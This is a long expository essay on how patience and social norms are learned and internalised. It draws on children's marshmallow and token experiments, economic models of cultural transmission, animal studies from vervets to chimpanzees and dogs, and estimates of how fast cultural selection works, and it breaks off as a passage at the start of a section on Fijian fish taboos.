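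Doebel and Munakata (2018), in *Group Influences on Engaging Self-Control*, tested whether small children wait longer when they think their group does. They gave 90 American three- and four-year-olds green T-shirts and told them they were in the green group. Some heard that the green group had waited for two marshmallows and an orange group hadn't. Others heard the reverse, and the rest heard nothing about what either group had done. The experimenter then left each child alone with one marshmallow for up to 15 minutes.

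Half of the children whose group had waited lasted the full 15 minutes. The median was 9.5 minutes for those whose group had not waited and three minutes for those who had heard nothing. The difference between the children whose group had waited and those whose group had not narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant after adjusting for age. In a second experiment, with 87 children, the researchers strengthened the children's attachment to the green group by telling them that it liked the same animals, foods and toys as they did. The difference was then clearer, with a median of 15 minutes for children whose group had waited and 5.8 minutes for those whose group had not.

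Trust cannot easily explain this, because in both conditions the children heard that somebody had waited and got two marshmallows. It may explain why the children who heard nothing gave up soonest, as they had no evidence that anyone got a second one. But the difference between them and the children whose group hadn't waited could also be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that the children's values changed. After the second experiment, they heard about pairs of unfamiliar children, one of whom had waited for a bigger reward, and said which was nicer or which they liked more. Children whose group had waited preferred the patient child 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the others. The children in the stories belonged to neither group, so group loyalty doesn't explain the answers, and Doebel and Munakata suggest that the participants had begun to internalise waiting as a value. But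 the participants answered within minutes of the experiment, and nobody checked whether they still felt the same a week later.

A similar experiment with 106 Japanese preschoolers had similar results. In *Group Influences on Children's Delay of Gratification*, Munakata, Yanaoka and colleagues gave each child six choices between one sticker now and three at the end of the session. Children chose to wait 59% of the time if their group had waited and 43% if it hadn't. Those whose group had waited also preferred patient children in stories more often, 63% of the time compared with 50%.

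Before making the choices, every child did a puzzle with an imaginary partner shown in a photograph. For half of the children, this partner was then placed in the orange group. These children favoured their own group, the green one, on only 44% of questions, compared with 64% for the other children, but they followed its example just as much. This result does not fit social identity theory well. The American results fit it better, since the group's example mattered only to children who favoured the green group. But only 24 of the American children did not favour it, too few to be confident that the example had no effect on them.

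### Marshmallows and presents

In *Cultures Crossing*, Yanaoka, Michaelson and Guild (2022) found that children's patience depended on what they were waiting for, which suggests that culture does not teach patience as a general value. They tested 80 children in Japan and 58 in the United States, all aged four or five. Some children chose between one marshmallow now and two later, and the others between one wrapped present now and two later. The longest wait was 15 minutes.

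| | Median wait for food | Median wait for presents |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 15.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| United States | 3.7 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

In Japan, people at a meal usually wait until everyone has food and then say "itadakimasu" ("I humbly receive") together before they start. Children do the same at nursery snack time. American children have less practice at waiting to eat, but they often have to wait to open presents until the end of a birthday party or until their parents get up on Christmas morning. Japanese children more often open a present as soon as they get it.

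Yanaoka and colleagues use habit to explain why each country's children were patient about one reward and impatient about the other. Neither a stronger general will nor a greater concern for the future can explain this pattern. Japanese children whose parents reported stronger habits of waiting to eat waited longer for marshmallows, with a correlation of 0.57, but not significantly longer for presents. The researchers did not measure habits of waiting to open presents, so the evidence for their explanation is weaker for the American children.

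Habit should also make willpower less necessary. Among the Japanese children, those whose parents rated them as better at suppressing impulses waited longer for presents but not reliably longer for food, as we would expect if the children waited for food out of habit. However, the overall test found no significant evidence that the importance of self-control depended on both country and reward, and the study was small for such a complicated comparison.

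A norm about meals could produce the same behaviour as a habit. A Japanese child may feel that starting to eat early is rude, and the children who disapproved more of breaking everyday rules, such as by leaving toys on the floor, did wait longer. The researchers think that such children learn customs more readily and then wait out of habit, but the data are also consistent with the children still following a rule they cared about. In either case, the children had learned when to wait rather than to be patient in general, much as Kochanska's toddlers seemed to internalise each kind of rule separately.

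### Lessons in patience

*Fostering Patience in the Classroom* (Alan and Ertac, 2017) describes a more ambitious attempt to teach patience, in 37 state primary schools in Istanbul. Alan and Ertac randomly chose 15 schools to teach an eight-week course in the spring of 2013, 10 to teach it that autumn, and 12 whose pupils never took it. The children were eight to ten years old. In one lesson they read about Zeynep, a girl who wants a bicycle but keeps seeing other things to buy. Her time machine shows her the future if she saves and the future if she doesn't. The children then built their own time machine and pretended to visit dates that mattered to them, such as the day they would get their school reports.

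The researchers measured patience with real gifts. They first offered each child two gifts now or a larger number in a week, and found how many gifts it took for the child to wait. Children who had taken the course needed 0.8 fewer gifts on average. In later rounds, the children divided five tokens between an earlier date and a later one, and earned interest on the tokens they put off.

| When the researchers measured | Tokens taken today by untaught children | Difference among taught children |
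|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 months after the course | 2.02 | 0.46 fewer |
| 6 to 12 months after, choosing anonymously | 2.23 | 0.64 to 0.72 fewer |
| Over two years after, with a two-week wait | 2.06 | 0.26 fewer |

The children chose anonymously, so they were probably not just trying to please a teacher. By the last round they had moved to middle schools, where the researchers found 63% of them. The effect was smaller but still there. In primary school, 23% of the untaught children got a low grade for behaviour, and the taught children were about 10 percentage points less likely to get one. The teachers who gave those grades had also taught the course, so the grades are weaker evidence than the tokens. In middle school, the taught children did not report better behaviour or self-control than the others.

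The course made children more patient, but the researchers found no overall effect on time consistency. When the choice was between next week and the week after, the course reduced the number of gifts children demanded by the same 0.8. The children had changed their plans more than they had improved at keeping them. Present-biased children benefited most at first, but in the last round the effect was clear only among those whose choices had been consistent before the course. The difference between the two groups in that round could be due to chance.

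It is unclear whether the children had acquired a norm. The teachers' training stressed that waiting isn't right for everyone, and one lesson, about twin sisters with different preferences, included the possibility of taking the earlier treat without regret. The course mainly taught the skill of imagining the future vividly. Alan and Ertac acknowledge that the children may also have come to admire patience and wanted to think of themselves as patient, but they do not claim that the course changed the children's underlying preferences. Differences in trust probably don't explain the results, because the researchers delivered the promised gifts to both taught and untaught children.

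A later experiment with chocolate came closer to the guilt example. Alan, Ertac and Gumus (2020), in *Does a Forward-Looking Perspective Affect Self-Control and the Demand for Commitment?*, had children plan in advance how much chocolate to eat, then let them eat it. Children who had been through an educational programme of this kind planned to eat less than other children, and then ate even less than they had planned. Too much guilt would have this effect, but so would finding it easier to wait than expected.

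### Why some parents invest in patience

The economists Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan proposed in 1997 that people can become more patient by making an effort to imagine future pleasures. Parents and teachers can make this effort easier or more rewarding. But teaching patience takes time, and some parents do much more of it than others. In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (2008), Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti tried to explain this difference with a model in which parents weigh the effort of teaching patience against how much it will benefit the child.

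In a simplified version, a child's life has two periods, and the child values it at

V = u₁ + B · u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the enjoyment of youth and of later life, and B is the child's patience. Suppose a craft brings 3 in youth, during a poor apprenticeship, and 10 later. Living on rents from land brings 6 in both periods. Raising B by 0.1 then adds 1.0 to the value of the craftsman's life but only 0.6 to the landowner's. If the parents' effort is equivalent to losing 0.8, parents who expect their son to learn the craft will teach him patience, and those who expect him to inherit land won't.

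Patience also affects which life the child chooses. The craft is better if 3 + 10B is greater than 6 + 6B, which means B is above 0.75. Patient children therefore choose occupations in which patience is an advantage, and have reason to teach it to their own children. Two families that differ only slightly at first can grow further apart with each generation. This requires borrowing to be hard, because an apprentice who could borrow freely against future earnings would not have to live poorly while young, and the timing of income would matter much less.

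Doepke and Zilibotti use the model to explain why the English landed elite lost its economic dominance. Craftsmen and merchants had cultivated patience and hard work because their occupations rewarded these traits, while landowners had cultivated a taste for leisure. When industrialisation offered large returns to people who would save and invest, the middle class was better prepared to do so.

The model shows how a value could spread without group selection because it benefits the children who learn it. It also predicts that parents will stop teaching patience when patience is no longer beneficial. But B is a weight on later life that doesn't change from day to day, so the model concerns steady impatience, not weakness of will. Its measure of benefit is also questionable. A more patient child counts as better off partly because the child gives more weight to old age, even if nothing that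 happens in either period has changed.

### Harvests and immigrants' children

A farmer who sows grain instead of eating it gives up food now for more food later. The return is much larger on some land, so patience may have benefited some farmers more than others. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, found that people today are more "long-term oriented" where the climate and soil gave higher returns to agricultural investment before industrialisation. Surveys measure long-term orientation with questions about matters such as thrift and perseverance.

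Patient people might have settled on the best land. To address this possibility, Galor and Özak used the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Maize and potatoes greatly raised the possible harvest in some parts of the Old World and hardly changed it in others, for reasons unrelated to how patient the inhabitants were. Long-term orientation was later greater where the new crops raised returns most. This is good evidence that the harvest influenced patience, but how it did so is less clear, because Galor and Özak attribute the effect to selection, adaptation and learning together. Patient farmers may have taught their children to save, but they may also have had more surviving children, who inherited whatever part of patience is genetic.

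Studying immigrants helps separate the effect of a family's culture from that of the country where a child grows up. In *Long-Term Orientation and Educational Performance* (2019), David Figlio and colleagues used Florida school and birth records to compare immigrant students whose families came from countries with different levels of long-term orientation, controlling for school quality and individual characteristics. Students from more long-term-oriented countries had higher reading and mathematics scores in third grade and improved more afterwards. They also missed less school, got into less trouble, repeated fewer years and were more likely to finish high school on time.

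These students lived under the same laws and in the same state, so local conditions can't easily explain the differences. The association was also stronger in schools with more immigrants who spoke the student's language, which suggests that children learned from other families as well as their own. But parents from countries with a long-term orientation were better at securing educational opportunities for their children, so some of the benefit may have come from the parents' patience rather than the children's own. Families also pass on genes, and emigrants are not a random sample of their country's population. The study did not measure whether children felt guilty about putting off homework.

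### Why condemn harmless pleasures?

Many societies condemn gluttony, drinking, immodest dress and sometimes music and dancing, and praise fasting and regular prayer. In *Moral disciplining* (2022), Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard argue that cooperation requires self-control, because a cheat gains immediately while an honest person benefits later from being trusted. People therefore condemn pleasures that they think weaken self-control, even when the pleasures themselves harm nobody.

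Lying about the cracked cart pays the seller today but puts later trade at risk, so a seller who discounts the future steeply is more likely to lie. If the neighbours believe that drinking makes people live for the moment, they have a reason to disapprove of a seller who drinks at noon. According to Fitouchi and colleagues, people think that intoxication releases impulses directly, that repeated indulgence makes them harder to resist, and that fasting and prayer train people to resist them. These beliefs would explain why communities try to correct a person's impatience, which might otherwise seem to be that person's own business.

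Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt offer the main rival explanation, tracing many of these norms to disgust and a concern for purity rather than to cooperation. Disgust better explains why people condemn acts that tempt hardly anyone. In a 1993 study, Haidt and colleagues asked people about a family that ate its dog after a car had killed it, and many thought it wrong even though nobody had been harmed. Moral disciplining is a more convincing explanation for norms against drinking and gluttony, which tempt many people and are not especially disgusting.

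Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a more self-interested motive in *Sex, drugs and moral goals* (2010). People committed to one partner lose if those around them are promiscuous, and they may oppose drugs because they associate drugs with casual sex. In the paper's surveys, attitudes to sex predicted views on drugs better than political ideology did. On this account, the norm protects the marriages of those who enforce it, and any benefit to the drug user's long-run interest is incidental.

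It is also doubtful whether small acts of self-denial strengthen self-control in general. Many psychologists used to compare willpower to a muscle, which tires with use and grows with exercise. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues tested the tiring effect on more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories and found almost none. They did not test whether exercise strengthens willpower, but Yanaoka and colleagues' results cast doubt on that too. Japanese children who had practised waiting at every meal were no better than American children at waiting to open a present. If self-discipline is usually specific to the situation in which it is practised, fasting may do little to make a seller honest. Fitouchi and colleagues can reply that their theory only requires people to believe that it does. That would explain why puritan norms spread, but not whether following them helps anyone to resist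 the 10 coins on Friday.

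## Are humans the only animals that internalise norms?

In 2003 Gintis wrote that he knew of no confirmed case of internalisation in any other species. He conceded that one reason might be that nobody had done the research. He still doubted that internalisation mattered much to other animals, because they pass on so little through culture. He thought animals with a long history of domestication, such as dogs, might be an exception.

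The claim that other animals don't internalise norms could rest on any of three beliefs about them:

- They do not learn what to want from one another.
- They learn preferences from one another but have no norms, meaning rules that the group upholds.
- They have norms, but follow them only because of how others will react.

Gintis would be right if any of these were true. Experiments have refuted the belief about preferences. Researchers disagree about whether animals have norms, and hardly anyone has tested whether an animal follows a norm for its own sake.

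### Borrowed tastes

The best-known field experiment is reported in *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions* (2013). Van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten gave boxes of pink and blue maize to four groups of wild vervet monkeys, 109 animals in all, in a South African game reserve. For each group they made one colour bitter with aloe, so two groups learned to eat only pink and two only blue. Some months later they offered both colours without the aloe. By then there were 27 infants who had never tasted either. According to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4*, 26 of them first ate only the colour their mothers preferred.

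Male vervets leave home when they mature. Ten of them moved to a group with the opposite colour preference, and all but one switched to the local colour. Scientific American's *Animal culture* reports that the exception was already the dominant male in his new group.

The males abandoned a preference they had learned from experience, but their goals may not have changed. A newcomer who sees everyone avoiding the blue maize has some reason to think that blue maize is bad in this area. He would then have a new belief about which food is safe, but the same desire not to be poisoned. The switch alone can't show whether the males wanted to fit in or were using the residents as a source of information.

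Critics also questioned whether the males were following the majority. Van Leeuwen, Acerbi and colleagues (2016), in *A reappreciation of 'conformity'*, pointed out that nearly all the residents ate the local colour, so a male who copied one resident at random would almost always have chosen it too. They suggested that moving to unknown territory might "reset" a monkey, so that it ignores what it knew before and learns like an infant. One could test this by checking whether a migrant switches after watching just one resident. The dispute is only about whom the males copied, but if the reset explanation is correct, a change of belief is more likely than a change of goal.

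The monkeys' behaviour after two later group splits is harder to explain as a search for information. *Resilience of experimentally-seeded dietary traditions in wild vervets*, by van de Waal, van Schaik and Whiten, reports on the largest of the groups, which preferred blue. High-ranking females monopolised the blue maize, so low-ranking ones often ate pink and learned it was no longer bitter. Six monkeys left to form their own group in 2012, and three more formed another in 2013. When the researchers tested these small groups, seven months after the first split and more than a year after the second, the females ate only blue. They knew that pink was edible, and the high-ranking females were no longer there to copy or to please. But they had probably also tasted the bitter pink maize during the training, and may still have disliked it. They also did not have to give up any food to eat only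 blue, since both colours were available.

Learned preferences do not always last when they conflict with existing ones. In *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, researchers trained some birds to open either red or blue almonds and returned them to their roosts as demonstrators. The roosts with blue demonstrators lost the preference for blue during the experiment, probably because the parrots already liked red better. Vervet monkeys don't simply follow custom either. When two groups had to work out how to open peanuts, *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* found only weak evidence that they favoured the most common method. They mostly adopted the methods that high-ranking monkeys used and those that worked best, and copying what works gives an animal a better way to get what it already wants.

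Laboratory rats provide better evidence that companions can change what an animal likes. In the 1980s the psychologist Bennett Galef showed that a rat that smells a food on another rat's breath will later prefer that food. This can even reverse an aversion. When Galef made rats ill after they ate a food, they refused it, but many began eating it again after meeting companions that had just eaten it. Rats even came to prefer a food they had smelled on a visibly sick companion. In a 1997 study, Galef and his colleagues recorded how rats moved their mouths and tongues when they tasted a flavour, and found that contact with a rat that had eaten it made them respond as if it tasted better. If it did taste better to them, their companions had changed what they enjoyed as well as what they expected.

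Even insects may acquire preferences in this way. In *Cultural flies*, Danchin and colleagues (2018) reported that female fruit flies prefer males of a colour they have seen another female mate with, and argued that such copying could produce lasting local traditions. About 68% of females copied the choice they had watched. If each female watched only one other, the preferred colour would have a 32% chance of changing from one female to the next, and would last for about three females on average. But if each of 100 young females had a 68% chance of choosing the colour most older females chose, the majority preference would change in fewer than one generation in a thousand.

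Thornquist and Crickmore (2019) thought that experimental error might explain the results. With about 63 flies in a typical experiment, chance should have made the results vary more than they did, and a separate test with only 36 chains of flies matched the predicted average suspiciously well. The powder that coloured the males also prevented courtship until they had groomed enough of it off, so uneven colouring could have favoured some males. Flies also copy less at certain air pressures, so a few days at those pressures could wipe out a tradition, however large the population. In *Response to comment on "Cultural flies"*, Pocheville, Noebel and colleagues (2019) replied that the critics had made mistakes in their analyses, and stood by the original conclusion.

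The flies are therefore doubtful evidence, but the rats and monkeys are enough to show that other animals also acquire preferences from each other. However, a rat that has come to like cinnamon does not seem to feel that it ought to eat it, and its companions don't object if it eats something else.

### Does anyone enforce the custom?

Psychologists disagree about what mental abilities people need to have norms, which makes it hard to decide whether animals have norms. Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *In search of animal normativity*, propose setting that disagreement aside at first and looking for a normative regularity, "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". A pattern is socially maintained only if animals stick to it because of how others treat those who do and those who don't. The treatment may be a bite, acceptance into the group or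 a refusal to cooperate. If all the animals in a dry valley drink at the only pool because they are thirsty, or young monkeys eat certain foods because they copy their mothers, the pattern is not socially maintained in this sense.

The proposal follows the example of research on animal culture. In the 1990s many psychologists denied that animals had culture because they thought culture required teaching or imitation. The field made more progress once researchers agreed to look for socially learned traditions first and then ask what kind of learning produced them.

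Several chimpanzee behaviours are candidates for normative regularities. In the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire, neighbouring communities prefer different tools for cracking nuts, some stone and some wood. Females who move to a community with less efficient habits adopt those habits, although better tools are available. At one zoo, the females of a group walked with their arms crossed, which slowed them down. Two females joined the group, and one soon took up the walk. Two years later, she seemed better integrated than the other, who had not. Her acceptance could have been a reward for conforming, or she could have been more sociable and so both copied more and made friends more easily, but two animals are too few to tell which.

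Captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults fighting or of a group hunting monkeys. This may mean that they regard infanticide as a norm violation, but an animal may also stare at something because it is rare or frightening. Their looking times don't show what they would do to the killer.

The definition also covers some cases that few people would call norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) gives the example of Mormon crickets, which march in swarms and eat those that stop. The marching fits the definition because it is a pattern that other crickets' behaviour keeps going. Westra and colleagues accept this result because they think very different mental processes can support social norms, including very simple ones.

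Sceptics usually want to see third-party punishment, in which a bystander punishes an offence against somebody else. An animal that bites a thief who took its own food may only be angry at the loss, whereas one that bites a thief who robbed a neighbour seems to care about the rule. The psychologists Marco Schmidt and Hannes Rakoczy argue that human children show this concern from about the age of three, by objecting to other people's violations, and that the evidence for apes is negative. In an experiment that Katrin Riedl and colleagues published in 2012, dominant chimpanzees punished thieves who took their own food but not those who took another chimpanzee's.

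The clearest case outside humans may be the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger fish but prefers the mucus that protects their skin. When a female takes mucus, her male partner chases her. But he has a stake in her behaviour, since an injured client may swim off and he would lose his meal. Chimpanzees have shown some interest in seeing wrongdoers suffer. In one experiment, they watched one person give somebody food and another tease somebody by withholding it. When a third person later attacked these people, the chimpanzees were more willing to open a door to keep watching if the victim was the teaser.

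Third-party punishment may also be too strict a test for norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem less eager to punish on others' behalf than early experiments suggested, and that the practice varies between cultures. A village can have a norm against cheating even if neighbours only stop trading with a cheat.

Sánchez (2024), in *Theory-Construction in Comparative Cognition*, raises the more basic objection that calling both human manners and chimpanzee hierarchies "normative" doesn't show that similar minds produce them. Similarly, the fact that bees and taxi drivers both find their way around tells us little about whether they do it by similar means. Sánchez complains that those who see norms in animals combine evidence from unrelated behaviours. They may cite border patrols to show that chimpanzees learn group traditions, and reactions to infanticide to show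 that chimpanzees punish. To show that chimpanzees have a sense of how things ought to be, researchers would need to find a single practice that chimpanzees learn from others, expect of one another and enforce, and would have to rule out simple self-interest.

The objection has less force against Westra and colleagues, who don't infer similar minds from similar behaviour. Their definition is a reasonable way to find out whether animals live under social pressure to conform, and many probably do. But Gintis's claim is about goals, and the crickets show that pressure can make an animal conform without giving it a new goal. A cricket that keeps marching to avoid being eaten is acting on an ordinary desire to stay alive, which it needn't have been taught.

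### Alone with a token

One experiment on chimpanzees could easily be adapted to test internalisation. Lydia Hopper and colleagues taught the highest-ranking female in each of two groups to exchange one of two kinds of token for food. One female got a piece of carrot for her token, and the other got a grape, which chimpanzees prefer. In the carrot group, most of the lower-ranking chimpanzees discovered that the other token got them a grape, but they kept choosing the one that got them carrots.

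The chimpanzees made these choices in view of the group. Westra and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with some choices in private. If the chimpanzees took the grape when alone, that would show that social pressure had been influencing them and that they had not internalised the custom. If they chose the carrot when alone, they might have internalised a norm or just formed a habit. To tell which, researchers would also have to find out how the group treats a chimpanzee who openly takes the grape.

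| Does the group react to a grape-taker? | Choice when alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Grape | Instrumental compliance |
| Yes | Carrot | Possibly an internalised norm |
| No | Grape | A liking for doing what others are doing at that moment |
| No | Carrot | A habit or a copied preference |

Showing that the chimpanzee had internalised a norm would still require several controls. The chimpanzee would have to be hungry enough, and the grape attractive enough, for obedience to be a real sacrifice. It would have to be sure that no one could see, hear or smell what it had done. It would also need enough private trials to learn that taking the grape has no bad consequences, because an animal that merely fears punishment should then gradually stop obeying.

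Van de Waal and colleagues approached seven low-ranking female vervets while they were alone, or with only their own young, and offered each a box with both colours of maize. This made the choice private, but it required no sacrifice, because either colour gave the female an equally good meal.

Dogs should be easier to test, since people forbid them things every day. In 2003 Josep Call and colleagues told dogs not to take a piece of food and then either watched them, turned away, closed their eyes or left the room. The dogs took more food when nobody was watching. Later work found that dogs also steal more when the food is in the dark. Both findings look like instrumental compliance.

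An older experiment had a different result. In 1968 Richard Solomon and colleagues published a study in which they hit puppies with a rolled-up newspaper for eating meat, but let them eat a less attractive dry food. They then left the hungry puppies alone with both foods. Puppies that had been hit the moment they touched the meat typically avoided it for days, while those that had been hit only after eating for 15 seconds typically ate it within minutes. The promptly punished puppies gave up the food they preferred even with nobody in the room, which most animal studies have not shown. But fear of the meat itself explains their behaviour well. If a puppy is learning to connect the taste with pain, the timing of the blow should matter a great deal, and the puppies had no reason to treat the meat as anything but dangerous.

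Many owners think that their dogs feel guilty, and guilt would be a sign of an internal sanction. In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz tested this by having owners forbid a treat and leave the room. She sometimes removed the treat herself and told the owner that the dog had eaten it. Dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not the dogs had disobeyed. The look therefore seems to be a response to an angry human. This makes it poor evidence of guilt, though dogs may still feel guilt.

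Some animals make sacrifices that no rule requires. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went hungry when they learned that taking food gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have sympathised with the other monkey or simply found its reaction unpleasant, but in either case they had not learned from their group that hurting others is wrong. Apes that humans have trained to use symbols provide more suggestive evidence, because some have used the symbol for "bad" to describe their own misbehaviour. But an ape could learn to use that symbol for whatever angers its keepers.

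Nobody appears to have run the full test on any species, so Gintis's doubt about the research still stands. But it would be unfair to demand certainty only about animals. When thousands of people waited at a pointless red light, the researchers could not rule out that some did so to please them. The evidence for humans is stronger mainly because people can also describe their guilt, and because they pay to keep promises nobody else knows about.

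### In the grip of a norm

The philosopher Allan Gibbard takes almost the opposite view to Gintis. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argues that other animals can internalise norms as people do, but that only language users can accept them.

For Gibbard, internalising a norm means having a certain kind of motivation to follow a pattern of behaviour, a kind that evolved because it helps individuals coordinate. When two dogs meet at the edge of a territory, the intruder usually gives way. An observer could state this as a rule, although neither dog could. People similarly keep a customary distance from each other in conversation, though most have never thought about it.

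Accepting a norm depends on discussion. People talk about what to do in situations they don't currently face, such as how to share the food if the harvest fails. They take positions, and others press them to be consistent. Accepting a norm roughly means being disposed to defend it in such a discussion and being motivated by it as a result.

Gibbard illustrates the difference with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 went on to the highest level, many of them in obvious distress. On Gibbard's reading, they accepted that it was wrong to go on, and would have said so in any calm discussion. But they had also internalised norms of cooperating and doing as they were told, and were in the "grip" of those norms.

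Much of the disagreement between Gibbard and Gintis comes from how they define "internalise". A dog that gives way at a boundary may have inherited this behaviour rather than learned it from others, and it need not feel anything like shame when it fails to give way. It would have internalised a norm by Gibbard's definition but not by Gintis's. A 14-month-old child who leaves a forbidden shelf alone may also have internalised a norm in Gibbard's sense without yet being able to accept one.

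The distinction still exposes a weakness in Gintis's argument, which depends on culture correcting people's goals quickly when the environment changes. Children who only absorb their elders' reactions will tend to acquire their elders' norms, including those that no longer work. Discussion lets people notice that a norm is out of date and agree on a new one before anyone has grown up with it. For example, after a landslide blocks the usual path, a village can decide in an evening that nobody may cut trees on the slope above.

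People can accept a rule and still break it, as Milgram's participants did. For culture to revise evolved goals quickly, people probably need to be able to both accept new norms and internalise them. If Gibbard is right that only language users can accept new norms, that would explain why the ability to do both is rare, even if other animals have something like internalisation.

### An instinct or an invention?

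If people are unusually good at internalising norms, the cause may be their genes or how they grow up. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich proposed in 2011 that humans evolved a psychology specifically for norms. They argued that once groups had stable customs and punished those who broke them, selection favoured children who quickly worked out the local rules and wanted to follow them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of such an innate system think it evolved only in humans, though the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has suggested that other great apes may share it.

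The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that norm psychology is a "cognitive gadget", which culture builds out of general abilities such as learning from reward and punishment. Reading is a useful comparison. Literate adults read quickly and effortlessly, using particular parts of the brain, but writing is too recent for selection to have produced genes for reading. Children learn to read because other people spend years teaching them. Heyes thinks that children may similarly learn to think in terms of rules, as well as which rules to follow.

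The evidence so far fits either theory. Children start to enforce rules at about three, which seems early for a cultural invention, but by then adults have been correcting them for most of their lives. An instinct would explain why all known societies have norms, but in all of them adults also approve and disapprove of what children do, and that may be enough for a gadget to develop. Children's tendency to copy even the pointless parts of an action, called over-imitation, once looked like a uniquely human adaptation for learning customs, but researchers have since reported it in dogs, which tend to copy their owners more than strangers.

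Of the two theories, Chudek and Henrich's makes it easier to explain how the gene in Gintis's model could spread. The gene had difficulty spreading while it was rare because a carrier could learn the norm only from the few people who already held it. But if everybody already followed a custom to avoid punishment, a carrier child could learn it from any adult. If carrying the gene lowers fitness by 1%, it will spread as long as internalising the custom raises fitness by slightly more than 1% compared with following it out of fear, for example by preventing lapses that others would punish. The dispute about animal norms matters to Gintis's model mainly because, if other apes uphold customs that they have not internalised, our ancestors may have done so too. The gene would then have appeared in a world that already had norms to learn.

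If Heyes is right, there is no gene specifically for internalising norms, but genes still affect how much children attend to other people and how rewarding they find approval. Such genes could have spread because they helped with all kinds of social learning, from finding food to making tools, even if internalising norms brought no advantage. Gintis listed side benefits like these among the ways the capacity could have become common. But selection on genes would then explain only children's attention to others and the reward they get from approval. The capacity to internalise norms would depend on how each generation brings up the next, and a society that stopped correcting its children could lose it within a lifetime.

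The theories also make different predictions about an ape raised with the steady praise, correction and explanation that a human child receives, and taught to eat carrots instead of grapes. If people have a specialised instinct that apes lack, the ape should learn which acts bring trouble and go back to the grapes when it is alone. If the capacity to internalise norms comes mostly from upbringing, the ape might keep to the carrots at least some of the time, even when alone. A return to the grapes would be harder to interpret, because apes may also differ from children in how much they care about approval, which Heyes's theory allows for.

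## What keeps internalised norms in line with survival, reproduction or welfare?

If people's untaught desires have drifted away from fitness, the parents who teach a norm and the neighbours who copy it have inherited the same faulty desires. Some process must therefore favour norms that raise fitness over norms that merely appeal to people, and it must work faster than genetic change, or culture would have no advantage over genes. Gintis does not identify this process in the five steps of his argument.

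### A norm worth six per cent

Differences in how many children parents raise may help keep internalised norms in line with fitness. If a norm raises fitness and children learn it at home, families that hold it will grow faster than families that don't. Suppose everyone can internalise norms, a child is equally likely to follow either parent, and the norm raises fitness by 6%, as in Bowles and Gintis's simulations. The ratio of holders to non-holders then grows by 6% each generation.

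When 1% of people hold the norm, there is one holder for every 99 non-holders. When 99% hold it, there are 99 holders for every non-holder. To get from one to the other, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The number of generations, n, is therefore given by

1.06ⁿ = 9,801, so n = ln 9,801 / ln 1.06 ≈ 9.19 / 0.0583 ≈ 158.

At 25 years per generation, this takes almost 4,000 years. A gene with the same advantage would take just as long in a model that gives each person one copy. Selection through parents favours fitness, as the argument requires, but is no faster than genetic selection. Culture could still be quicker at the start, because people can invent a new rule in an afternoon, while a useful mutation may not appear for thousands of years.

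Henrich and Henrich (2010) point out in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* that learning only from parents also lets mistakes build up. Suppose the norm gives a 6% advantage, but 3% of the children who would otherwise have learned it misunderstand or forget it. The norm would then never spread beyond about 47% of the population, and if the error rate were above 5.7%, it would die out. Families can therefore preserve a moderately useful norm only if they teach it very accurately or their children can correct it by learning from somebody else.

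### Copying, conquest and reform

Payoff-based copying can be much faster. Suppose each villager compares their situation with that of one random neighbour a year, and has a 10% chance of adopting the neighbour's norm if the neighbour seems better off. A norm that makes its holders look better off would spread from 1% to 99% of the village in about 92 years. But such copying won't correct a faulty objective function, as Gintis concedes, because the herder with his feasts may attract more imitators than a neighbour who raises a fourth child. It brings behaviour closest to maximising fitness when people's desires already match fitness, and so need the least correction.

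Competition between groups favours norms that help a group to grow, win wars or attract newcomers. In the simulations it eliminated harmful norms, but competition between real groups may be too slow to do so. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographic records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups broke up or disappeared. They found rates of roughly 2% to 31% per generation, and concluded that a single helpful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. That is faster than the 4,000 years above, but too slow to keep up with an environment that changes every few generations. Competition between groups also favours the success of the group, which may come at its members' expense.

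Copying healthy old people is a more promising way to find norms that promote survival. If someone has reached 70 in good health, her habits have at least not killed her. Copying survivors at random would do little to speed the spread of good habits, because a habit that raised the chance of reaching old age by 6% would spread no faster than one that raised the number of births by 6%. But people can choose whom to copy. Henrich and Henrich describe learners who take most of their customs from their families, then update them by copying older people who seem healthier, more skilled or more respected. A respected elder can influence far more people than any parent has children, so the elder's habits can spread faster.

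Copying healthy elders has two weaknesses. Judged by health alone, an elder who never had children is as good a model as one who had six, so the method may promote long life at the expense of reproduction. People also can't tell which of an elder's habits kept her healthy, so they may copy her prayers and clothes along with her diet.

Deliberate reform can be the fastest process, but it serves whatever goals the reformers have, and its success is limited by how well they understand the problem. Reformers who want people to live longer may succeed, but few have tried to maximise the number of descendants anyone has.

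### Fish taboos in Fiji

Some food customs solve problems that the people who follow them don't understand. Henrich and Henrich cite Native Americans who cooked maize with lye, ash or lime, which releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. They studied whether the same is true of a custom on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea creatures.

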